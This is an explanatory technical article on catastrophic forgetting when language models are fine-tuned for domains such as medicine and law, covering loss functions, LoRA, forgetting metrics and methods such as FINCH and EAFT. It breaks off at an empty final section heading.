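# Catastrophic Forgetting in Domain Fine-Tuning of Language Models, and Distillation as a Cheaper Alternative

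## Full fine-tuning, forgetting and distillation in brief

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network learns something new and sharply loses abilities it had before. In large language models, this usually happens when a general model is trained further for a specialised field. For example, a hospital trains a model on medical records, and the model gets better at medicine but worse at mathematics, programming or following plain instructions. Full fine-tuning is the least selective way to specialise a model because it lets every parameter change. Knowledge distillation instead trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. A large part of its appeal is that students are often much smaller than their teachers and so cheaper to run.

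### What training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web.

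Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate a prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their toy model knows four words and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training needs a number for how bad such a prediction was. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text:

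$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $w_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $T$ for the number of predictions. If the next word is "all", the toy model's loss at that position is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$. If the next word is "that" instead, the same prediction gives a loss of $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$. The loss is zero when the model assigns the right word a probability of 1.

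Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The training text is the only data these two formulas use. If that text is all statutes, the loss has no term that rises when the model gets worse at arithmetic.

During this kind of training, the model always receives the true preceding words, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing, a term unrelated to the teacher in distillation. When the finished model writes, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, and this difference matters for distillation.

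### Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using raw text from the new domain. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on prompts paired with the answers the model should give, usually counting only the answer tokens. A legal publisher that had a million pages of case law but no questions would use continued pretraining. If it had ten thousand questions answered by lawyers, it would use SFT. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Jurafsky and Martin, for instance, count continued pretraining as a form of fine-tuning, so it is worth checking what data a given paper used.

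LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, answers a separate question: which weights move. It works with either kind of data. A language model consists largely of matrices that multiply their input, and LoRA freezes each such matrix $\theta_0$ and trains a small correction beside it. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, a layer with input $x$ then gives

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x$$

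If $\theta_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 16$, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it needed up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning and a third of the graphics memory.

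Training starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so the correction initially adds nothing and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Once $\theta_B$ changes, the correction applies to every input, arithmetic as well as statutes, and the model may then behave differently on any of them. The original weights do not change, however, so anyone who has kept the correction separate can remove it.

### How far apart two models are

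To say how much a model has drifted from its earlier self, or how closely a student matches its teacher, researchers need a measure of distance between two sets of predictions. Most use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with $Q$ when the tokens really come from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If further training flattened the toy model's prediction to 0.25 for each of its four words, the divergence from the old prediction to the new one would be about 0.17, and the divergence from the new to the old would be about 0.20. Because the order matters, a paper that reports "the KL" without giving the direction is incomplete.

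### Where the idea comes from

Catastrophic forgetting is older than language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material when he ran networks through standard memory experiments, in which items are presented one after another and then tested.

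The speed of forgetting in neural networks startled researchers. Psychologists already knew that new learning interferes with old learning in humans, but that decline is gradual. French attributes the difference to neural networks storing everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets them generalise to cases they have never seen, but it also means that a change made for one sum affects all the others.

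*The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes the trade-off behind forgetting. A learning system needs plasticity to take in new material and stability to keep the old. Too much plasticity makes it overwrite what it knew, while too much stability entrenches what it learned early and leaves it learning little afterwards. A remedy for forgetting therefore has to be tested on whether the model learns the new material as well as whether it keeps the old, since a model that learned nothing from the medical records would also have forgotten nothing. The paper also notes that neural networks learn well when old and new examples alternate in small steps. Mixing old material into new training, now called replay, is still one of the main remedies.

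Results from a network trained on simple addition may not carry over to modern language models, which have been pretrained on a vast scale. French describes 1993 work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Catastrophic interference then disappeared, because new items resembled what the network had already learned. Pretraining may not protect a language model in the same way, because people specialise a model when their text differs from most of what it has seen.

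### How researchers measure forgetting

The standard way to measure forgetting is to score the model before and after training on benchmarks unrelated to the new domain, then compare the scores. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general ability measured this way, though other training set-ups lose far less. The same few benchmarks are used repeatedly.

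| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems, much harder than GSM8K |
| MMLU | 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU, with up to ten options per question and more reasoning |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write, which automatic tests then run |
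| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| MedCalc | Clinical values, such as a risk score, to work out from a patient's notes |

MedCalc is the odd one out, because it measures something that a medical fine-tune ought to improve. The others usually stand for general ability.

The usual method of measuring forgetting, which subtracts the average score after fine-tuning from the average before it, can miss forgetting entirely. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 test questions right. After fine-tuning, it misses 12 of those 60 but correctly answers 12 others that it used to miss. Its score is still 60, so the usual method records no forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that go from right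 to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in the average is the second share minus the first.

Their data include a case close to the imaginary one. Qwen2.5-Coder is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with continued pretraining on code. On a group of logic tests, the version with 7 billion weights lost 9.5% of the questions and gained 9.7%, while its accuracy, corrected for guessing, went from 52.5% to 51.9%. Harmon and colleagues argue that such gains do not make up for the losses, since learning about one American president does not make up for forgetting another. That seems right for facts but is less obvious for logic puzzles, where problems of a given type are much alike and users may care mostly that average accuracy holds steady.

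Not every flipped answer is a change in the model, either. Two models that toss a coin on every two-option question will appear to show 25% forgetting, because a quarter of the questions will happen to go from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. With $k$ options per question and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, they expect chance alone to produce

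$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

of the right-to-wrong flips. For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, that is 2 percentage points, so a raw loss of 10 points becomes 8. (The paper's own worked example says "about 6%", which does not follow from its formula.) The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, which is crude.

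It also leaves out the noise that comes from the models in the study drawing their answers partly at random, so that even an unchanged model would not answer identically twice. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that seems to have hardly changed from the model it started from, shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, which gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. The coder model's 9.5% is well above both figures, although a smaller and less accurate model's answers probably vary more between runs.

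The wording of the test also affects how much forgetting it measures. When asked in ordinary chat form who was president, some of the coder models replied and then wrote code, often with the answer inside it, where the scoring program could not find it. Forgetting looked large on this test, but much of it disappeared when Harmon and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question to show the format. A lower score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it no longer presents the knowledge in the expected form. The second is still a defect for users, but it is much easier to fix.

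Testing skills separately can also make the damage look smaller than it is in use. *SFT-as-Context* gives the example of MathIF, a benchmark that requires a model to solve a mathematics problem correctly while following an extra rule, such as writing only in lowercase. A model that gets better at mathematics but worse at following instructions can fail these questions even though its mathematics score has risen.

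### The practical choice

Someone who wants a model for medicine or law has roughly three options. The first is to fully fine-tune a large model and accept whatever abilities it loses.

The second is to fine-tune it gently. One simple way is to lower the learning rate, which *HyperRepair* (2026) lists among the changes that can reduce the damage. *RAFT* (2026) sorts the more elaborate methods into replay, penalties that keep the weights or outputs near their old values, and methods such as LoRA that let only part of the model change.

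The third approach is to train a smaller student model from a teacher model. The student can learn from text the teacher generated (off-policy distillation), or generate its own text and learn from the teacher's scores for it (on-policy distillation).

These options overlap. *RAFT* combines SFT with on-policy distillation to protect general ability, and in self-distillation the teacher is the same model, sometimes an earlier copy of it, so the student is no smaller. "Distillation" therefore covers two proposals: making a cheaper model, and changing a model without damaging its existing abilities. We can infer little about cost from evidence for the second, because a student as large as its teacher is no cheaper to run. Even when the student is smaller, someone has to pay for the teacher's answers, and the student starts with less general ability than the large model had.

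## How training on narrow text changes unrelated answers

A training step on legal text that contains no arithmetic can still change the model's answer to an arithmetic question, because the model uses the same weights for both subjects. Calculus gives the approximate size of this unintended change and shows what it depends on.

### One training step

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on statutes. For each batch of sixteen passages, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. A gradient-descent step then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The model uses the adjusted weights for every prompt, so training on statutes can change its answers about long division as well as tenancy law.

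Training on one example changes a model's answer to another input by an amount that depends on how similarly the two inputs use the weights. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies this influence. For example, training a network on a picture of a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that uses the same framework, measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients they produce, and reports that this similarity stays fairly stable during training.

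The same idea works for whole tasks. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on something the model can already do and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the new text, with gradients $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ at the current weights $\theta$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the old loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;-\; \eta\, g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

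The product $g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}}$ measures gradient overlap by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If it is positive, training on either task changes the weights in mostly the same direction, so a step on statutes also improves arithmetic. If it is negative, the changes mostly oppose each other and arithmetic gets worse.

The last term measures curvature using the Hessian $H_{\text{old}}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. When a model has fully learned arithmetic, the old loss is at a minimum, so $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the overlap term vanishes. The harm from a step of a given length then depends on its direction, ranging from none where the loss is flat to a lot where it curves sharply upward. Halving the learning rate halves the overlap term and quarters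 the curvature term.

### A toy example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its old loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2/2$, so it does the old task perfectly whenever the weights add to 2. The new loss is $(w_1-3)^2/2$, which is zero when $w_1$ equals 3. The model starts at $(1,1)$, where the old loss is zero.

The new gradient at the starting point $(1,1)$ is $(-2,0)$. One step with $\eta=0.1$ takes the model to $(1.2,1)$ and raises the old loss to 0.02. One step with $\eta=0.5$ takes it to $(2,1)$ and raises the old loss to 0.5. A learning rate five times larger makes the increase in the old loss 25 times larger, because the old gradient is zero at the start and the increase comes entirely from curvature.

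A second step with $\eta=0.1$ raises the old loss from 0.02 to about 0.072. Gradient overlap now accounts for 0.036 of this increase, and curvature for only 0.016. The model is no longer at a minimum of the old loss, so gradient descent on the old task would lower $w_1$, while descent on the new task raises it.

Training on the new loss alone ends at $(3,1)$, where the old loss is 2, although $(3,-1)$ would have satisfied both tasks. The model had enough capacity for both, but it forgot the old task because the new loss does not depend on $w_2$, so training never changed it. If we train on the sum of the two losses instead, the only minimum is $(3,-1)$. Replay works in the same way, because including old examples in training moves $w_2$ to a value that fits the old task.

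In the toy model, a lower learning rate does not reduce forgetting at equal progress on the new task. Since $w_2$ stays at 1, the old loss is always $(w_1-1)^2/2$, which depends only on how far $w_1$ has moved. With $\eta=0.1$, the model needs seven steps to pass $w_1=2$, the point that the larger learning rate reached in one, but the old loss at that point is 0.5 either way. In a real model with billions of weights, a lower learning rate may lead to a different solution that does less harm, but only experiments can show whether it does.

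### Slope and curvature in real networks

Many researchers drop the overlap term. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) assumes that training on the old task has converged, so forgetting depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature of the old task's loss. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same approximation to language models that learn a safety task and a capability task one after the other. Training on safety first tended to produce more forgetting, which the paper suggests may be because curvature is higher after the safety task.

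The overlap is not always small enough to ignore. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured both terms of the expansion in small image classifiers after 20 steps on a new task, starting from the weights at the end of the old task and treating all 20 steps as one change. In networks that had learned the old task to 97–99% accuracy, the slope (the overlap of the old gradient with the total weight change) made up 10–35% of the combined size of the two terms. In a network that had reached only 78%, it made up 57% in the setting where forgetting was slow and 23% where it was fast. That network still had a large gradient on the old task, almost as large as the new task's in the slow setting.

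A pretrained language model probably resembles the half-trained network in some respects. It can usually still improve at mathematics or law with more training, so its gradient on those tasks is not zero. This is a reason to keep the overlap term, but it does not justify applying Kwapong's percentages to a model thousands of times larger.

A large network has so many weights that changing them in a random direction would almost never raise its loss on an old task sharply. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training on a new task routinely does. Nearly 10% of the weight change from the new task lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old task's loss rises most steeply. Random weight changes caused negligible forgetting by comparison. The pattern held even when the old task was classifying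 images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data cannot be the whole explanation.

Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to low rank. Training on the old task leaves weight matrices that pass signals strongly in only a few directions, and the old loss is most sensitive along those directions. The new gradient passes through the same matrices, so it concentrates there too. They prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear functions of a real language model, and their experiments use small networks. In those experiments, the curvature term tracked the early rise in old-task loss well. The overlap term captured little of the rise and sometimes had the wrong sign.

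If the same holds in language models, it would explain how fine-tuning on statutes can make a model worse at arithmetic, even though the two kinds of text have almost nothing in common. Both would depend on the same few sensitive directions in the weights.

### When the loss is high, the steps are long

The expansion requires old data, which people who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, looked for a warning sign in the new data alone. They proved that a single step of plain gradient descent can raise the old loss by at most

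$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} \;+\; C_2\,\eta^2\, L_{\text{batch}}$$

where $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the current batch of new text and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network.

The proof starts from the fact that the average old loss cannot rise by more than the largest change in the log-probability of any single old answer. An expansion like the one above limits that change by the length of the new gradient, which is at most a constant times the square root of the new loss. This last bound holds with equality in the toy example, where the new loss starts at 2 and its gradient has length $\sqrt{2\times 2}=2$.

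To cover every possible old task, the proof discards direction. It replaces the overlap of the two gradients with the product of their lengths, so a batch that would improve arithmetic gets the same bound as a batch that would ruin it, provided their losses are equal. The result is a ceiling on the damage, and the real damage may be far below it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this and use the bound only to motivate a learning-rate schedule, which they call FINCH:

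$$\eta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\bar L_i$ is a running average of recent batch losses, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ caps the learning rate. Leaving the cap aside, a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a loss of 1. The usual schedule raises the learning rate over the first few percent of training and then lowers it gradually, so it uses some of its highest learning rates early, while the loss on the new text is still high. FINCH instead starts with a low learning rate and raises it as the loss falls.

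The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B on three tasks that the models initially did badly: following instructions in Galician, undergraduate chemistry, and memorising facts about 200 invented authors. Prashant and colleagues measured forgetting as the average change on MMLU, IFEval and two tests of common sense. The invented authors gave these results:

| Model and training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on general tests, in points |
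|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| SFT with a low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT with a low learning rate | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The average changes for both models on all three tasks add up to a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 for FINCH. The paper's headline figure of 93% less forgetting comes from this sum. Gains offset losses in this sum, and Harmon and colleagues showed that an average can stay the same even when many individual answers change. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B's stated confidence on the author task also became a worse guide to whether it was right, though less so than with ordinary SFT.

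These strong results go beyond the toy example, in which no schedule could have helped, but the theorem may not explain them. It covers plain gradient descent, where a longer gradient means a longer step. The experiments used AdamW, the common choice for language models, which largely removes that relationship by rescaling each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. FINCH may work because it makes smaller updates early in training, for reasons that the bound does not capture.

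For the low-learning-rate comparison, Prashant and colleagues picked the largest learning rate that kept forgetting under 2 points on validation tests, and trained for at most five passes through the data. That model may have stopped training before it learned the facts. The table shows that FINCH learns more within the same training limit, which matters in practice, but it does not show how much the low-learning-rate model would forget if it learned as much as FINCH.

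### Which tokens do the damage

FINCH treats all tokens in a batch alike. In a rival approach, *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the forgetting to a few tokens, which they call "confident conflicts", where the training data contradict a confident prediction by the model. In their example, a model that would call an object a ball has to learn to write "truncated icosahedron".

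To find such tokens they need two numbers at each position. One is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training data. The other is the entropy of its whole prediction,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v)\,\log P_t(v)$$

where $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. A confident conflict has low entropy and a low probability for the required token. An unfamiliar name also has a low probability, but usually with high entropy, because the model has no firm expectation that it must give up.

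In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss every token that ranked in the lowest 15% on both measures, and forgetting nearly disappeared. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the training directly. However, the model may have forgotten less because it trained on fewer tokens, regardless of which ones were excluded. A fair control would exclude other tokens with the same total effect on the weights.

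Their full method, EAFT, keeps every token and multiplies its loss by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \tilde H_t\,\log P_t(y_t), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20}$$

where $y_t$ is the token in the training data. The method computes entropy from the 20 likeliest tokens only, which is almost as accurate as using the whole vocabulary and much cheaper.

The table below illustrates the effect with three invented positions. In the two confident cases, the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each. In the unsure case, it gives 20 tokens 0.05 each. The gradient column shows the length of the gradient with respect to the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

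| Position | Probability of the required token | Loss | Gradient length | EAFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Unsure | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Confident and contradicted | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.39 | 0.04 |

EAFT therefore removes most of the push from the contradicted token and leaves the unsure one untouched.

Diao and colleagues tested EAFT on models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The most convincing mathematics result is for Qwen2.5-32B, which had a lot of room to improve. Ordinary SFT raised its average mathematics score from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered its general average by 3.2 points. EAFT raised the mathematics score to 65.5 and lowered the general average by 1.1 points. With Qwen3-4B, EAFT reduced the drop in the general average from 4.6 points to 1.0, but ordinary SFT had raised the mathematics score by only about a point, so EAFT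 could match it by learning very little. A medical fine-tune of a related 4B model had the same weakness, because EAFT reduced the general drop from 4.8 points to 1.6 but both methods gained only about one point on the medical task.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) raises a serious objection to the theory behind EAFT. It argues that uncertain tokens, which EAFT favours, dominate the SFT gradient and drive the model away from its starting point. This is plainly right when uncertain tokens are compared with confident, correct ones, since their gradients in the table are 0.97 and 0.02 respectively, but the argument leaves out contradicted tokens. Diao and colleagues describe the gradient from these confident conflicts as very large, but in the table it is only about 1.4 times the gradient from an unsure token. The loss on a contradicted token can grow without limit, but this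 gradient can never exceed $\sqrt2$. Its effect on the weights also depends on the network, so the table doesn't show how much harm one token does. Still, a few conflicts would have to do unusual harm per token to outweigh thousands of uncertain tokens, so it is important to count the conflicts.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs and counted the confident conflicts, which are tokens with both low probability and low entropy. About a quarter of the tokens in a batch had low probability and about a quarter had low entropy, but on average fewer than one token per batch had both. Ordinary SFT still reduced the general average from 66.8 to 55.8. Excluding confident conflicts gave 55.0, and EAFT gave 57.8. Confident conflicts cannot be the general cause of forgetting, because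 the model lost 11 points with almost none of them in the data. They may still matter in data that contain many of them, as the mathematics data of Diao and colleagues apparently did. A hospital or publisher could check its own data for them by running the original model over it once before training.

Scholz and colleagues also point out that methods like EAFT may fail because they limit changes on the new text, where the model has to change, but not on other prompts. Elastic weight consolidation gave the best protection in their tests, with the model keeping a general average of 65.1. It uses a sample of general data to estimate which weights matter for that data, then penalises changes to them.

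The model fine-tuned on translation still lost abilities close to the new task. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 71.1 on three tests of following instructions about a translation, such as keeping a formal tone. Ordinary SFT lowered the average to 32.3, and elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop by only three points. When a prompt asked for formal Spanish, the fine-tuned models wrote the informal "contigo". Scholz and colleagues suspect that the weights used to follow these instructions are active on every translation example and so keep receiving gradients from the new task. They did not measure how individual weights changed, but their explanation is consistent with Ren and Sutherland's account, in which training changes predictions most for inputs that resemble the training data. For a legal fine-tune, this suggests testing nearby skills, such as summarising a contract in plain English,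 as well as mathematics and code.

EAFT has a further drawback for medicine and law because it protects whatever the model is confident about. If a guideline has changed or a court has overturned a ruling, the correction is a confident conflict, and EAFT suppresses it. Diao and colleagues list this limitation and warn that EAFT cannot replace ordinary SFT everywhere.

### What changes inside the model

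Losses and test scores show that a model has forgotten something, but not where in the model the damage is. Two studies compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, presented at ICML, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 576 of them. The study compared SFT on science questions with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

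To find the attention heads responsible for an answer, Rojas Nunez and colleagues took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in some detail, such as the molecule. They copied the outputs of individual heads from one question into the other and searched for a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, that would switch the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning (RL), it had about 296 and included 68%. The gap was similar in the runs that scored highest on the science questions, where the circuit included 59.0% of the original heads with SFT and 72.5% with RL after two passes through the data. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its predictions had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL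 divergence.

Some overlap with the original circuit would occur by chance. A circuit of 265 heads is 46% of all heads in the model, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. SFT's 52% is barely above that. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search finds somewhat different heads each time it runs. The paper doesn't report how well two searches on the same unchanged model agree, which would help to decide between these explanations. RL's 68% is well above its chance level of 51%, so the difference between the methods is probably real, at least in this model.

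The circuit analysis has a weaker connection to forgetting. It traced circuits for chemistry questions, which belong to the domain of the new training, but not for the forgotten abilities, which included programming and instruction following. It is also unclear what the RL run shows. The methods section describes RL as starting from the model that had already gone through SFT, but the chart of head retention shows both methods starting from the original model. If RL came second, it may have restored heads that SFT had displaced, which is different from preserving them.

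Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts in the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. They ran 100 million tokens of medical papers through each model and recorded which neurons were active in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Medical fine-tuning changed the pattern of active neurons only slightly, and the weights remained very similar.

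Tanwar and colleagues then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and measured how much of the difference lay along directions already prominent in each matrix. For the attention matrices of two medical models, the share was between 0.75 and 0.99, so fine-tuning had mostly strengthened or weakened existing directions. For two of the three feed-forward matrices, gate and up, it was only 0.20 to 0.28. They conclude that new domain knowledge enters the model mainly through these two matrices. Models for mathematics and code showed the same pattern less strongly.

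The shape of the matrices may partly explain the low scores. In Llama-3-8B, the gate and up matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so their existing directions can span at most 4,096 of the 14,336 dimensions in which the study looks for change. Even a random change would fall mostly outside those directions. The low scores may still reflect new knowledge, but a comparison with random changes of the same size would make the case much stronger.

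Small internal changes do not prove that fine-tuning is mostly harmless, because the loss expansion shows that a short step in a steep direction can do more damage than a long step in a nearly flat one. Tanwar and colleagues measured neuron activity on medical papers, which might not reveal a change that ruins the model's ability to write code. Their method compares finished models, so it cannot show which changes came first or which contributed to a lost ability.

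Establishing a cause requires an intervention. Copying head outputs between two questions shows that those heads influence a chemistry answer in the finished model, but not that changing them during training made the model worse at something else. To test whether a change made during training causes such a loss, a researcher could restore the original gate and up matrices in a medical model and see whether its general ability returns, or freeze them during training and see whether the model keeps that ability.

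Scholz and colleagues tested an earlier theory that forgetting begins with damage to the bottom layers of the network. They kept the bottom four layers of Llama 3.1 8B fixed while training the rest on Spanish. The model's general average was 54.3, slightly below the 55.8 it scored when all layers were trained.

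## How much ability is lost, and the training choices that decide it

Published estimates of how much ability fine-tuning erases range from a few percent to almost all of it, and much of the variation comes from how people train. In one 2026 experiment, the same small model learned the same medical calculations in two training runs that differed only in learning rate. It kept 90% of its programming score in one run and less than 2% in the other.

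### Do larger models forget more?

In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues reported that continual fine-tuning, in which a model learns one task after another, damaged language models' knowledge and reasoning, and that the damage grew with model size. Harmon and colleagues put the loss in that study at about 10% on MMLU. However, when they compared almost 30 post-trained models with their starting models on 12 public benchmarks, they found that forgetting was mostly low to moderate and that larger models usually forgot slightly less.

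Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models as an experiment, whereas Harmon and colleagues studied finished models that companies and research groups had chosen to publish. Groups usually don't release models they have ruined, so the results from Harmon and colleagues show what competent teams achieve when they tune their settings and check the outcome, and a hospital's first attempt may go worse.

Larger models may also appear to forget more because they have more to lose. Harmon and colleagues estimate the most that a model could forget on a test with $k$ options per question as

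$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1}$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ is its accuracy before training. On a four-option test, a model with 30% accuracy truly knows about 7% of the answers by this measure, and a model with 60% accuracy knows about 47%. Many small models in 2023 scored close to chance on MMLU, so they had little to forget. This could account for some of the trend that Luo and colleagues saw, but not for the opposite trend in the later study.

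The breadth of the training data seems to matter too, although Harmon and colleagues could not isolate a single cause. The OpenThinker models, trained to reason on a broad mix of problems, forgot a low to moderate amount, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on narrower data, forgot a lot. Some of the OpenCodeReasoner models' errors were in format, because they gave the number instead of the option's letter when a question's options were numbers. Models trained on only a small set of reasoning examples, such as s1.1 and LIMO, hardly changed.

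### Losses that the usual tests miss

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven instruction-following models for law and for medicine. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 4 and 80 billion weights. For SFT, each model made one pass through 60,000 examples, half from the new domain and half general. Thede and colleagues then measured a long list of abilities and habits with 28 benchmarks. They found no consistent effect of model size, but large differences between families. These are the relative changes after SFT on the legal mixture:

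| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code, while Qwen held steady. Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%, with the largest drop in Llama. The ability to use long documents was one of the few that hardly declined.

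After legal training, the largest Qwen model's scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, the two standard tests, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Anyone who ran only the standard tests would have missed that loss.

Some of these changes are not really losses. For example, a lawyer may prefer shorter answers. Gemma's tendency to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%, but declining such a task is sometimes correct. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a change depends on the application. Their average across all abilities is therefore hard to interpret, because it counts both missing bullet points and wrong answers as losses.

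The training objective also affected how much ability was lost. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. With matched data, the average decline was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT. Applying DPO after SFT also recovered some of the lost ability, including most of what Llama had lost in following instructions.

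### A five-fold change in the learning rate

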